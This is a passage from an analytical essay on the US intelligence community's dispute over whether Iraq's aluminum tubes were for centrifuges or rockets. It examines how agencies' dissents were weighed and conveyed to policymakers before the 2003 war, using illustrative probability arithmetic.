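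The contractors told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that all their information, including NGIC's analysis, came from the CIA. They did not ask to speak to NGIC or DOE. "This was internal to the agency," one of them said. The committee concluded that the CIA had shown the contractors only analysis that supported its own view.

A memoir excerpted in National Review, evidently George Tenet's *At the Center of the Storm* (2007), gives the CIA's side. It says that the CIA tested its theory by assembling a "red team" of experts from Oak Ridge National Laboratory who had built centrifuges, and that they found the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. The contractors in the Senate committee's report are probably the same people, though government censors blacked out their affiliation.

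If the red team's members had built centrifuges, their opinion on whether the tubes could serve as rotors deserved respect. But no agency denied that the tubes could be made into rotors, and centrifuge experience did not qualify the team to rule out rockets. The name "red team" also hardly fits, because a red team is normally supposed to attack a conclusion, and this one had a day, no contact with the critics and a file compiled by the agency whose conclusion it was reviewing.

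The contractors had some contact with DOE. Before joining the team, one of them had received a tutorial on 81 mm rockets from a DOE analyst, but he told the committee it had been "pretty meaningless" to him because he didn't yet know about the dispute. The CIA had also risked asking Oak Ridge about the tubes' narrow diameter, and got a lukewarm answer.

A review like the contractors' is some evidence if the reviewers might have objected. Suppose, for illustration, that experts who see only one side's file endorse that side's conclusion 90 percent of the time when it is right and 80 percent of the time when it is wrong. Their endorsement multiplies the odds that the conclusion is right by 0.9/0.8, so someone who was 70 percent sure beforehand should then be about 72 percent sure.

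On 13 September, The New York Times printed an administration official's claim that Oak Ridge's best experts agreed with the CIA. The contractors said they saw none of the intelligence on the tubes until three days later, so their review cannot have been the basis for that claim.

### The engineers who said yes

In January 2003, after the NIE but before Secretary Powell's speech to the UN, CIA analysts asked Defense Department rocket engineers how Iraq's tubes compared with those in US weapons. The engineers said, as they later told the Senate committee, that the tubes were more precise than necessary but usable for rockets.

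One engineer told the Senate committee that he had expected the CIA to want an objective opinion, but came to believe that the CIA's WINPAC analyst "had an agenda" and was trying to steer the engineers toward saying that the tubes were not for rockets. He said this after the invasion, when nobody had found a nuclear program, which may have affected his memory. The analyst disputed other parts of the engineers' account, including which measurements he had given them and whether they had advised him to ask for the Italian specifications.

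If the engineer was right about the steering, his answer deserved more weight because it went against the pressure. Under that pressure, the CIA could expect some experts to agree with it even if the tubes were for rockets, but it had much less reason to expect them to disagree if the tubes were unusable in rockets. The engineers were also the first designers of this kind of rocket that the CIA is known to have consulted.

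What they said still partly supported the CIA. They had confirmed that the tolerances were tighter than a rocket required, as the agency had been saying for a year and a half, but not that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets, the claim the NIE's case depended on.

### The meeting of 25 September 2002

The national intelligence officer for strategic and nuclear programs, who oversaw this part of the NIE, brought the agencies' analysts together on 25 September 2002 to settle the draft. His staff had assembled the text from existing papers to save time. The majority's section on the tubes came from the CIA's September paper, so the other agencies were deciding whether to endorse an argument the CIA had already written.

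The CIA and DIA supported the draft. According to the *Case Study*, so did the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyzes satellite images, now called the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. DOE and INR dissented. DIA represented NGIC, which did not attend even though the draft cited its analysis. DOE's analysts knew about the matching rocket and NGIC's did not, but because NGIC was absent, they missed a chance to compare notes.

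The four agencies in the majority did not provide four separate judgments. DIA gave some reasons in its own papers, mainly that the tubes resembled the centrifuge rotors Iraq had built in the late 1980s, but those rotors were 96 mm across, with walls 6 mm thick. DIA had also repeated WINPAC's errors about the alloy and wall thickness of Zippe's rotors. A reviewer could have suspected copying, because two agencies are unlikely to make the same odd mistakes independently.

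Neither NSA nor the imagery agency is known to have had anyone who could assess a rotor or a rocket. They could have contributed evidence from their own work, but the commission found that satellite images gave little insight into Iraq's nuclear activities. It judged that signals intelligence had mattered in some ways that remain secret but was not useful overall. The two agencies' support may have reflected trust in the CIA.

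The table applies the earlier arithmetic to the vote. It assumes that each independent opinion is right 70 percent of the time and that the reviewer starts with even odds. Each opinion in favor multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each opinion against divides them by 7/3. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how reliable the agencies were.

| How the reviewer counts | For centrifuges | Against | Probability of centrifuges |
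|---|---|---|---|
| Every agency at the meeting is independent | 4 | 2 | 84% |
| DIA, NSA and the imagery agency repeat the CIA, and INR repeats DOE | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The same, plus NGIC and the IAEA as independent opinions | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| The same, plus the IAEA but not NGIC | 1 | 2 | 30% |

The last row is closest to what a well-informed reviewer should have concluded from the opinions alone. It gives the majority slightly too little weight, because DIA had heard of DOE's objections and might have been persuaded by them. On Lackey's view, DIA's choice to trust the CIA therefore counts as some evidence. But the same is true of INR's choice to trust DOE, so the two roughly cancel out.

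### Whether to vote at all

An obvious objection to settling an engineering question this way is that the number of agencies that believe a rotor will work has no effect on whether it will. At this meeting, people who analyzed satellite photographs also had the same standing as people whose laboratories had developed centrifuges. A scientific body would have asked the specialists to resolve the point, or to say what evidence would resolve it.

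Unlike a scientific paper, an NIE has to report where the agencies stand, so that policymakers know who disagrees and about what. An estimate that gave only DOE's view would have concealed that the CIA rejected it. The meeting also could not simply have deferred to the designated experts, because DOE, the authority on centrifuges, and NGIC, the authority on rockets, disagreed. The NIE printed long dissents from DOE and INR.

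This is a good defense of recording the positions, but it doesn't make the number of agencies on each side evidence about the tubes. A reader could have drawn a conclusion about the tubes from "most agencies believe" only by knowing which agencies had done their own analysis, and on which half of the question.

The memoir's account of a later stage suggests that the vote depended partly on how well representatives argued their case. The National Foreign Intelligence Board, made up of the agency heads or their deputies, had to approve the estimate. According to the passage in National Review, DOE's representative was not a technical expert and could not explain his department's view convincingly, despite several opportunities. If so, DOE chose its spokesman badly. But its reasons had been available in writing for more than a year, and board members who wanted to understand them could have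 asked to hear from one of the analysts.

### How independent the dissenters were

The dissenters were not independent of each other either, because INR deferred to DOE on the engineering. A reviewer should not have counted them as two separate technical opinions. INR's decision to defer still counted slightly in DOE's favor, because INR did not follow DOE on everything.

DOE in turn depended on the IAEA for its best evidence. It knew of the matching rocket only from the inspectors' records, so an error in those records would have misled both agencies. Until the IAEA tested the old tubes, both also relied on Iraq's account of what alloy they were made from.

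DOE and the IAEA were much more independent on centrifuges. DOE published its first doubts four weeks before it reported the match. The IAEA's experts had experience with aluminum centrifuges that DOE's scientists mostly lacked, and they rejected the CIA's case after hearing it from the WINPAC analyst in person. Their agreement with DOE was therefore stronger evidence than DIA's agreement with the CIA.

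Foreign intelligence services were also more hesitant than most American agencies. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought the tubes could be used in centrifuges after some modification, but noted that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear program.

The most independent evidence came after the NIE, when the IAEA went back to Iraq. Its inspectors found workers making propellant and warheads, and a spot check turned up 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes. If they had found an idle factory and no rockets, the case that the IAEA and DOE had made would have been badly damaged. The inspectors also followed the paperwork for the tolerances. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that each time the rocket engineers had asked their ministry to approve a change, a matching request had gone out to potential suppliers.

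DOE's independence had limits, however. The national intelligence officer said he had asked DOE at the September meeting why it agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and had not fully understood its logic. The DOE analyst who attended told the presidential commission that there had been no political pressure, but conceded that DOE "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding the program. If that was why DOE agreed, it might have done so whatever its analysts thought of the evidence, and readers of the NIE could not have known.

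## What the people who decided were told

On 9 May 2001 DOE reported that the tubes matched those of a rocket Iraq already made. It published the finding in a secret newsletter on Intelink, a website open to the intelligence agencies and the White House. Sixteen months later Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were really suited only to nuclear weapons programs. Her staff could have looked up DOE's finding by then, but most of the papers senior officials received on the tubes came from the CIA.

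*How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (Barstow, Broad and Gerth 2004), a New York Times investigation published in October 2004, gives the fullest account of what the White House knew. It relies heavily on officials who spoke anonymously two years after the events, some of whom had reputations to protect. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had agreed to postpone this part of its own inquiry, so its investigators could not ask White House officials what they had known.

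### Papers for a few readers

Barstow and colleagues count at least 15 CIA reports on the tubes between April 2001 and September 2002. The CIA told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it had sent many of them only to senior policymakers because the reports were for the president, answered a policymaker's specific question or covered a very narrow subject.

The reasons for the restriction were ordinary, but it let mistakes go uncorrected. Although DOE's analysts could correct the CIA about Zippe's centrifuge, they had no way to warn readers about mistakes in papers that DOE had never seen.

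The CIA's conclusion grew firmer during 2002. In January the agency wrote that Iraq's purchases were "consistent with" an attempt to restart uranium enrichment. In March it wrote that Iraq "currently may be trying" to rebuild its centrifuge program, and in August that Iraq "has begun" to do so. Iraq kept seeking tubes and other equipment in those months, but the CIA gave no new reason to think that the tubes were for centrifuges.

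The presidential commission found in its *Case Study* that articles in the president's daily brief were too short to express much doubt, and that their attention-grabbing headlines expressed none. It also warned that "a daily drumbeat of reports on the same topic" seems to confirm a claim even when every report comes from the same source.

A reader who starts with even odds that the tubes were for centrifuges, and raises the odds by 10 percent after each report, will reach odds of 1.1¹⁵, or about 4.2 to 1, after 15 reports. That is a probability of 81 percent. If all 15 reports repeat one argument, only the first should count, and the probability should be 52 percent.

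People who have read the reports disagree about whether they mentioned the dispute. Several congressional and intelligence officials told Barstow and colleagues that none of the 15 reports informed policymakers of DOE's dissent. CIA officials replied that the reports had described the debate at least in general terms, though one conceded that some "weren't as well caveated" as they should have been. The commission wrote that the CIA had told senior policymakers about a disagreement. These accounts could all be true if the CIA mentioned, in a phrase or in a briefing, that views differed, without saying that the dissenters were DOE's centrifuge experts or giving their reasons.

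The word "some" in the CIA's long paper of September 2002 could mislead readers about who disagreed with the agency. According to the *Case Study*, the CIA acknowledged in the paper that "some" in the intelligence community thought conventional weapons were "more likely end-uses" for the tubes. It added that NGIC, the "national experts on conventional military systems", considered such uses "highly unlikely". The CIA gave the qualifications of the experts who agreed with it without saying that the "some" who disagreed included the government's main centrifuge experts.

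### Who knew that there was a dispute

George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, said he did not learn of the debate until mid-September 2002. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence therefore concluded that until then he could have given the president only the CIA's view. Tenet told the committee's investigators that he did not expect to hear dissenting opinions "until the issue gets joined" at the top of the intelligence community.

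A director cannot follow every argument among thousands of analysts, so it is reasonable to leave most disputes to people lower down, as long as they pass on the important ones. By the summer of 2002 the tubes were the main evidence for the CIA's claim that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear program, and apparently nobody had told the director that DOE rejected that evidence.

Some White House staff knew about the dispute much earlier. A senior administration official told Barstow and colleagues that he had attended at least half a dozen CIA briefings on the tubes and knew by late 2001 that opinions differed. Four CIA officials said that their analysts had repeatedly explained the competing views to senior staff of the National Security Council, which Rice oversaw. If these accounts are right, people working for Rice knew about the dispute nearly a year before the head of American intelligence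 did.

Two other officials said that Rice knew of a debate before her television interview on 8 September 2002, but did not learn until soon afterward that the other side thought the tubes were for rockets. Another official said that President Bush learned of the debate at roughly the same time. Vice President Dick Cheney's spokesman said that Cheney knew about it around the time of the NIE.

A generalist reviewer who is told only that experts disagree can do little with that. Someone who had heard that the tubes might be for rockets could have asked what Iraq's rockets looked like. If the officials' account is right, Rice could not have asked this before her interview, but she could have asked what the experts disagreed about.

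### September 2002 in public

The public first heard about the tubes in detail on 8 September, when The New York Times published a front-page article by Judith Miller and Michael Gordon. The article, excerpted on the website of the documentary film Leading to War, described "specially designed aluminum tubes" that American officials believed were for centrifuges. It gave no hint of a dispute. Cheney and Rice discussed the tubes on television the same day.

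The table sets their statements, and two earlier ones by Cheney, beside what the agencies had written in secret.

| Date | In public | In classified papers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Cheney: Saddam Hussein "is actively pursuing nuclear weapons at this time" | CIA, March 2002: Iraq "currently may be trying to reconstitute" its centrifuge program |
| 26 August 2002 | Cheney: "We now know" that Saddam has resumed his efforts to acquire nuclear weapons | CIA, August 2002: Iraq's purchases indicate that it "has begun reconstituting" its centrifuge program |
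| 8 September 2002 | Rice: the tubes "are only really suited for nuclear weapons programs" | CIA, June 2001: the tubes could be rocket bodies, though this is less likely |
| 8 September 2002 | Cheney: "absolute certainty" that Saddam is buying equipment to build a nuclear weapon | DOE, August 2001: use of the tubes in centrifuges is "credible but unlikely" |

Cheney's August statement is the closest to the classified text, because the CIA had by then concluded that Iraq was restarting its centrifuge program. Rice's phrase resembles the words "little use" in the CIA's first paper on the tubes, a claim the agency softened two months after that paper.

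The CIA also missed a chance to correct the public version. On 11 September the White House asked it to check a sentence for the president about Iraq's attempts to buy "high-strength aluminum tubes used in centrifuges to enrich uranium". Barstow and colleagues report that the CIA suggested no changes, although the sentence left out the rocket explanation and the dispute. Bush used almost the same words at the United Nations the next day.

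On 13 September The New York Times first mentioned the disagreement, in the sixth paragraph of an article on page A13. An administration official quoted in the article called it a "footnote, not a split". That day DOE ordered its employees not to discuss the subject with reporters. The department later said it was reminding them to protect nuclear secrets, not suppressing dissent.

Members of Congress heard about the debate in closed hearings that month, and several Democrats said afterward that secrecy rules had kept them from mentioning it. A senior CIA official recalled warning members not to talk publicly about rockets, because Iraq would then adopt rockets as its explanation. This worry made little sense for these tubes, because Iraq had already declared the matching rocket tubes to inspectors in 1996.

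Some DOE specialists got around the silence by quietly helping Albright's organization, the Institute for Science and International Security, publish unclassified doubts about the centrifuge theory, starting on 23 September. The Washington Post ran a short article about the doubts on page A18, and many large newspapers ran nothing. Reporters did not know that leading government experts had helped.

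Administration officials later gave Barstow and colleagues two main defenses. They said that Tenet had repeatedly assured them that the tubes were for centrifuges, and that the intelligence agencies, including DOE, largely agreed that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Rice made a similar point on CNN in October 2004, when she acknowledged the debate about the tubes but stressed the evidence as a whole, according to VOA's *Rice Stands by Pre-War Assessment of Iraqi Nuclear Ambitions* (2004).

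Officials who could not test a rotor themselves had to rely on someone, and the obvious person was George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence. But if his testimony is accurate, he did not know until mid-September 2002 that DOE disagreed with the CIA. He could not have weighed DOE's objections before then, so his earlier assurances were less reliable than they seemed. Tenet has also said that he "made it clear" to the White House that the nuclear case was weaker than the cases for chemical and biological weapons.

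The strongest statements came before the agreement among the agencies that was cited to support them. Rice and Cheney spoke on 8 September, before the agencies had met to settle the NIE. In their most recent joint estimate on the subject, from December 2001, the agencies had written only that Iraq's purchases "suggest possible preparation for a renewed uranium enrichment program".

### How the estimate presented the dispute

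The Senate committee received the 93-page NIE on 2 October 2002, nine days before the Senate voted on the war. Like its text on the tubes, the NIE's wider case that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program came from existing papers, mainly one by the CIA and one by the DIA.

The majority's conclusions formed the main text, while DOE and INR put their objections in boxes. The detailed arguments and the long dissents went into an annex. This is a common way to print a dissent. Anyone who read to the end had the reasons on both sides, but most readers saw the majority's conclusions first.

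INR doubted the reports that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa, but the drafters, working in haste, accidentally printed its objection in the section on the tubes. Someone who turned to the passage about uranium would not have found it there.

Even careful readers have disagreed about how confident the agencies were. The commission's *Case Study* reports moderate confidence in the judgment that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program, while Barstow and colleagues report high confidence. The NIE's own list of confidence levels was ambiguous, with no separate entry for that judgment. It listed high confidence that Iraq was "continuing, and in some areas expanding" its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs, and moderate confidence that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009.

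### The same dispute in shorter versions

The key judgments, a summary at the front of the NIE, were the part a busy official was most likely to read. According to their passage on the tubes, "most agencies" believed that the tubes and several other purchases were "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment program. DOE's view followed in parentheses. The department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the program but thought the tubes were probably not part of it.

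This accurately stated DOE's position but made the agencies look more united than they were. DOE and the CIA reached the same conclusion but doubted much of each other's evidence. The CIA relied mainly on the tubes, while DOE's representative relied largely on the reported uranium deal with Niger, which many CIA analysts distrusted. Apart from the tubes and the Niger report, the evidence was mainly purchases of magnets and machine tools, and reports about Iraq's nuclear scientists. The Senate committee later found that none of this other evidence showed that Iraq had recently restarted its program.

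INR used its own box in the key judgments to say that the evidence as a whole did not amount to a compelling case, and to explain why it doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. Someone who read only the key judgments would have known that two agencies dissented on the tubes, but DOE's technical case was only in the longer text.

Bush also received a one-page President's Summary, which, according to the *Case Study*, included INR's judgment that the evidence "indicates, at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". Truthdig's *Bush Was Warned Repeatedly on Aluminum Tubes* summarizes later reporting by Murray Waas of National Journal, who found that Bush had been told "directly and repeatedly" that the tubes might be for conventional weapons. The president therefore appears to have been told that the evidence was disputed, but it is much less clear whether anyone explained why.

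The public version left out the most. On 4 October Tenet published an unclassified white paper. Staff had begun it in May at the request of National Security Council officials, and later took its key judgments from the NIE to keep the two documents consistent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two and found two notable differences on nuclear weapons. The white paper omitted INR's dissent on whether Iraq would have a nuclear weapon within the decade, and it described the dispute about the tubes differently.

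The NIE said that "most agencies" thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The white paper changed this to "most intelligence specialists", and said that "some" believed the tubes were probably for conventional weapons. This turned a claim about agencies into a claim about individual experts. The NIE's majority included two agencies that collect intelligence but do not analyze evidence from every kind of source. The four agencies that do were split two to two on the tubes. By DOE's account, most of its nuclear experts disagreed with the CIA. The white paper did not mention that the dissenters included the department with most of the government's centrifuge expertise.

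The officials who drafted the unclassified paper said that such papers never mention disagreements between agencies, because a foreign country might learn which cover stories Americans would believe. That rule may be sound, but it doesn't explain why they replaced "agencies" with "specialists".

Senator John Kerry had not read the NIE when he voted to authorize war and had relied on a briefing from Tenet, according to a spokeswoman. In explaining his vote, he cited the white paper's statement that "all U.S. intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". INR did agree with that, but it was not persuaded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and had access to the classified arguments, voted against the war partly because of doubts about the tubes.

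John Edwards, who sat on the same committee, had the same access but still told the Senate that "we know" Saddam was doing everything he could to build nuclear weapons. The Senate passed the resolution by 77 votes to 23.

### An analysis in the name of the United States

In December 2002 CIA analysts left the dissents out of a classified paper. On 7 December Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programs. Ten days later the analysts finished their review, "U.S. Analysis of Iraq's Declaration". They made only two points about nuclear weapons: Iraq had not explained its purchase of tubes "we believe suitable for use" in centrifuges, and it had not acknowledged trying to buy uranium from Niger.

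The CIA's review for the president left out DOE's and INR's dissent on the tubes and INR's doubts about the Niger uranium claim. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the review went to the president before DOE or INR could comment on the draft.

An INR analyst complained by email that his bureau had not been invited to approve points described as the American position. A CIA analyst answered that all agencies had been invited to take part. The INR analyst replied that he and DOE's analysts had examined Iraq's declaration at the CIA, but had left before anyone drafted the points and had not known that anyone was preparing them. He added that the CIA already knew what he and the DOE analysts thought.

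His last point is the strongest. DOE and INR had both dissented on the tubes in the NIE two months earlier, so the CIA did not need another meeting to learn their views. The CIA received his complaint on 23 December, but a week later the same two claims appeared without the dissents in talking points for a national intelligence officer. Whether the omission was deliberate or careless, a reader who saw "U.S." in the title had reason to think that the agencies had settled their differences.

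A DOE analyst wrote to a colleague at INR that Iraq's failure to comply with UN demands was a strong case in itself. He warned that the administration would "ultimately look foolish" if officials tried to make the case decisive by adding the claims about the tubes and Niger.

Bush mentioned the tubes again in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, saying that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "suitable for nuclear weapons production". An official who helped check the speech told Barstow and colleagues that the White House had chosen this phrase to reflect DOE's doubts, since DOE accepted that Iraq could modify the tubes for centrifuges. The phrase was defensible, but few listeners would have guessed that "suitable" was a concession. Bush did not mention that the IAEA had told the Security Council the day before that the tubes appeared consistent with Iraq's explanation and would not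 be suitable for centrifuges unless modified.

### Powell decides aloud

Secretary of State Colin Powell had more warning than anyone else who made the case in public. INR, his department's intelligence bureau, published nothing on the tubes for other agencies until October 2002, but Barstow and colleagues report that its analysts had sent him their doubts about the CIA's theory in late 2001.

Powell's speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 grew out of a CIA draft. In December the National Security Council had asked the CIA for a response to Iraq's declaration, and then for more detail. On 24 January the National Security Council asked for still more, because it thought the nuclear case was weak. Four days later the national intelligence officer working on the draft learned that Powell would deliver the speech.

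The CIA's draft of the speech contained errors about the tubes. It claimed that Iraq was paying $20 to $35 per tube, when steel tubes for rockets cost as little as 50 cents. Iraq had agreed to pay no more than $17.50, and engineers who design American rockets said that steel was more expensive to manufacture. The draft also claimed that Iraq wanted tubes so round that it would reject one the speaker had rolled under his hand, because rolling would deform it. DOE engineers told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that hand pressure would not do this to a strong aluminum tube with walls 3.3 mm thick. Neither claim was in the final speech.

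Powell spent several days at CIA headquarters going over the draft with analysts, and an official from his department said Powell wanted corroboration for every piece of intelligence. INR sent him a list of 38 claims it considered weak or unsubstantiated. His team removed or changed 28 of them to meet INR's objections. In a second memo, on 3 February, INR called the new draft "vastly improved" but listed several remaining problems. One was the claim that the precision of Iraq's tubes far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets. INR told Powell that the most comparable American rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy and had similar tolerances.

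Two days later Powell told the Security Council about the dispute, which Rice and Cheney had not mentioned on 8 September. He said that "most U.S. experts" thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" thought they were for rockets. The NIE had attributed the centrifuge view to "most agencies", not most experts. Powell did not say that the other experts included many of the government's own centrifuge specialists. The Union of Concerned Scientists quotes a speaker on Australian television who said that his friends at DOE were shocked to be "thrown in the same camp as the Iraqis".

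Powell then tried to settle the question himself. He said he was no expert on centrifuge tubes, but that two things seemed odd to him as an old soldier. He said the tubes were made to far tighter tolerances than the United States required for comparable rockets, and that Iraq had kept refining its specifications from one batch to the next. He asked why anyone would take such trouble over a rocket that would soon blow up.

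A generalist reviewer could fairly ask that question, but Powell used it as an argument when he could have looked for the answer. Iraq had already told the IAEA's inspectors that it wanted more accurate rockets, and the inspectors had documents that supported this. Powell's first point was a technical claim that he could not check. The Defense Department's rocket engineers gave it some support, but INR had specifically warned him against it, and he still presented it to the Council as fact.

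Powell had the right to overrule INR. Its former head told the Senate committee that if Powell did not accept its analysis, "it's our fault, not his", because INR had failed to persuade him. He added that a secretary who believed everything the intelligence agencies told him would be a fool. The national intelligence officer also said that the CIA agreed with all the intelligence in the final draft.

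Richard Boucher, Powell's spokesman, told Barstow and colleagues that Powell's task was to present the views of the United States, so he "went with the overall judgment of the intelligence community" as Tenet reported it. This justifies telling the Council that most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but not making the argument about tolerances, which Powell presented as his own reason to believe those agencies. Listeners who trusted his judgment could not have known that his own analysts had told him two days earlier that the argument's main premise was wrong.

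## Unable to judge or unwilling to

When Secretary Powell told the Security Council that Iraq's tubes were far more precise than comparable American rockets required, his own analysts had already warned him against the claim in a memo. Perhaps he could not tell whether they or the CIA were right. Perhaps he thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who doubted a threat from Iraq. Or perhaps he wanted a stronger speech. Most people who accepted that the tubes were for centrifuges could have done so for any of these reasons, or a mixture of them.

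A wrong choice between experts shows the limits of lay judgment only if the people choosing were unable to judge the evidence, rather than unwilling to. If jurors convict someone because they misunderstood the DNA evidence, the trial is a reason to be wary of asking laypeople to weigh such evidence. But the verdict doesn't show how well jurors understand DNA evidence if they had decided to convict before the trial began.

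### What each explanation predicts

People who cannot tell which experts are right should be unsure. Their opinions should shift with the latest persuasive briefing, and their mistakes should sometimes favor one side and sometimes the other. They also have no reason to hide the experts' disagreement from others.

People who put the burden of proof on doubters can be expected to lean toward believing there is a threat whenever the evidence is ambiguous, in private as much as in public, and whether or not anyone is planning a war. Strong evidence should still change their minds.

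We would expect people who want a particular answer to examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, avoid tests that might go against them, and leave out dissent when they write for others. We would also expect them to be slow to give up that answer once the evidence for it has collapsed.

Three Democratic senators, John D. Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, wrote in additional views printed with the 2004 report of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it was "no coincidence" that the NIE's errors "all broke in one direction". The NIE exaggerated Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical programs and the purpose of its drones. Four unrelated mistakes, each equally likely to go either way, would all go the same way one time in eight, but these mistakes were related because analysts had assumed in every case that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons. The pattern is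 a reason to doubt that people were merely confused, but it can't show whether they were too cautious about Iraq or wanted a case for war.

### The search for political pressure

The Senate committee looked for policymakers who had pressured analysts. Its chairman, Pat Roberts, appealed at least nine times for officials to come forward, but no analyst told the committee that anyone had pushed for a change of judgment on Iraq's weapons. One analyst reported pressure at a closed hearing, but he was referring to a dispute about Cuba. Vice President Cheney visited the CIA five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003, and analysts who met him described probing questions but no demands.

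The presidential WMD Commission also found no pressure. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) blamed poor collection, errors of analysis and old assumptions, and urged policymakers to question analysts more sharply in future. INR's former head, an especially persuasive witness because the bureau had dissented on the tubes, said that policymakers "never once applied any pressure" for the "right" answer on Iraq.

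These denials deserve some weight, but both inquiries had limits. Roberts questioned analysts at a hearing where senior intelligence officials were present. People who shade a judgment to suit their superiors may not notice, and those who do have good reason to keep quiet. The commission also had no authority to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence they received. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* traces this restriction to a footnote about the commission's charter. Slate's *The Big Idea* adds that the commissioners needed the president who had appointed them, and the agencies they were criticizing, to accept their reforms. That is a reason to check their finding, though not evidence against it. Carnegie Endowment (2005) faulted them for ignoring a lawsuit whose plaintiff claimed to have lost his position after refusing to falsify his reporting, though it conceded that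 the claim might be untrue.

The inquiries also disagreed with their critics about what counts as pressure. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) defines politicization as manipulating intelligence to reflect policy preferences. It distinguishes direct politicization, which means bullying analysts, from indirect politicization, which means signaling which answers are welcome and rewarding or punishing people accordingly. The Senate committee's questions were best suited to finding bullying. PBS (2004) reported that Rockefeller thought the committee's definition of pressure was too narrow and pointed to the stream of ominous public statements about Iraq.

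The three senators had some evidence of stronger pressure on analysts. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization, who hears complaints about biased analysis, told the committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Tenet confirmed that some officials had complained to him about repeated requests for the same work. He advised them to stop answering if they had nothing new to say.

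Most of the evidence of pressure on analysts concerns Iraq's alleged links to al-Qaeda. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence told the committee that the repeated questioning she knew of was about terrorism, not weapons, although Richard Kerr, who led the agency's own review, recalled heavy questioning on both. In the best-documented case, Pentagon policy staff went to a meeting of analysts in August 2002 and objected to a draft on Iraq and terrorism. The analysts made some changes but kept their conclusions. Nobody has documented any pressure over the tubes, which analysts got wrong.

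On the tubes, though, the White House had little need to press the CIA. The agency had published its conclusion in April 2001, five months before the September 11 attacks, and there is no record that anyone in the White House had asked for it. A wish to please the president on the eve of war can't explain a judgment made that early, but it could help explain why the agency didn't recheck it.

Some people inside the agencies thought the political atmosphere affected the analysis. Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. According to the *Case Study*, the officer in that post told the commission about a "zeitgeist" shaped by the conviction that war was coming, but he also said he did not see how analysts could have reached a different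 view with the intelligence they had. WINPAC analysts reported that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. In an April 2004 survey, however, 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts said that opinionated managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytic directorate, so the problem was not limited to work on Iraq.

People can also hold to an answer because they don't want to admit a mistake, even without political pressure. By March 2005 the CIA's analysts accepted that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but the agency had not published a reassessment. Two WINPAC analysts who pressed in late 2003 for corrections on biological and chemical weapons said the center had made them leave. These events took place after the war, when the technical questions were much easier to answer.

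After the NIE came out, the White House had less excuse for not knowing about the dispute. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) quotes the one-page summary prepared for the president, which stated that INR and DOE believed the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, INR head Carl Ford had also discussed the possibility that Iraq had not restarted its program with senior officials.

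The Senate committee did not publish its findings on officials' public statements until June 2008. Rockefeller, by then its chairman, told the Senate, in remarks reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, that officials had dropped the caveats and ignored the dissents. The committee's report was milder on the nuclear program. The committee found that senior officials' statements generally matched the agencies' estimates but did not convey how much the agencies disagreed.

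The two halves of that finding point to different explanations. A person who can't judge the engineering may reasonably believe the CIA when most of the agencies agree with it. But that person can still say that the experts disagree, so being unable to judge the engineering doesn't excuse leaving out DOE's view.

### Doubt counted as danger

The evidence is clearer that analysts put the burden of proof on Iraq. The commission wrote in its *Case Study* that analysts had come to require evidence that Iraq did not have forbidden weapons. They began with a reasonable working assumption that it did, based on the surprise of 1991 and Iraq's later deceptions, and gradually stopped considering that they could be wrong.

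The same assumption shaped the search for new evidence. The agencies gave their human intelligence collectors written lists of questions to ask sources about Iraq's weapons. The Senate committee's staff reviewed the lists from the years before the war and found that every question presumed Iraq had active programs. Such questions made it harder for collectors to learn that it had none.

Deciding in advance how much evidence will count leads to different mistakes than a lack of training does. CIA and DIA analysts who dismissed the matching rocket as a cover story understood what a match was, but they had already decided that it would count for little. More engineering knowledge would not have helped them much, since the WINPAC analyst had plenty and made the same mistake.

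The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 2006 article on the official inquiries that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to a fundamentally different conclusion. The WMD Commission came close to agreeing. It wrote that the NIE would still have been wrong but "far more defensible" if it had rested openly on Iraq's past conduct.

This argument is stronger for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Iraq had failed to account for chemical stockpiles it had once declared, so it was natural to suspect that some remained. The nuclear judgment depended mostly on a recent purchase that the agencies could examine. Many analysts told the commission they could not see how they could have reached any other conclusion about Iraq's programs, but INR reached a different one about the nuclear program from the same evidence. Better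 analysis could have led the other agencies to INR's position, rather than only changing how confident they were in their own.

### The Department of Energy's two answers

In the NIE, DOE judged that the tubes were probably for rockets but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Both could have been true, since a country can buy rocket parts and work on a bomb at the same time. But DOE accepted the majority's conclusion after rejecting the main evidence for it.

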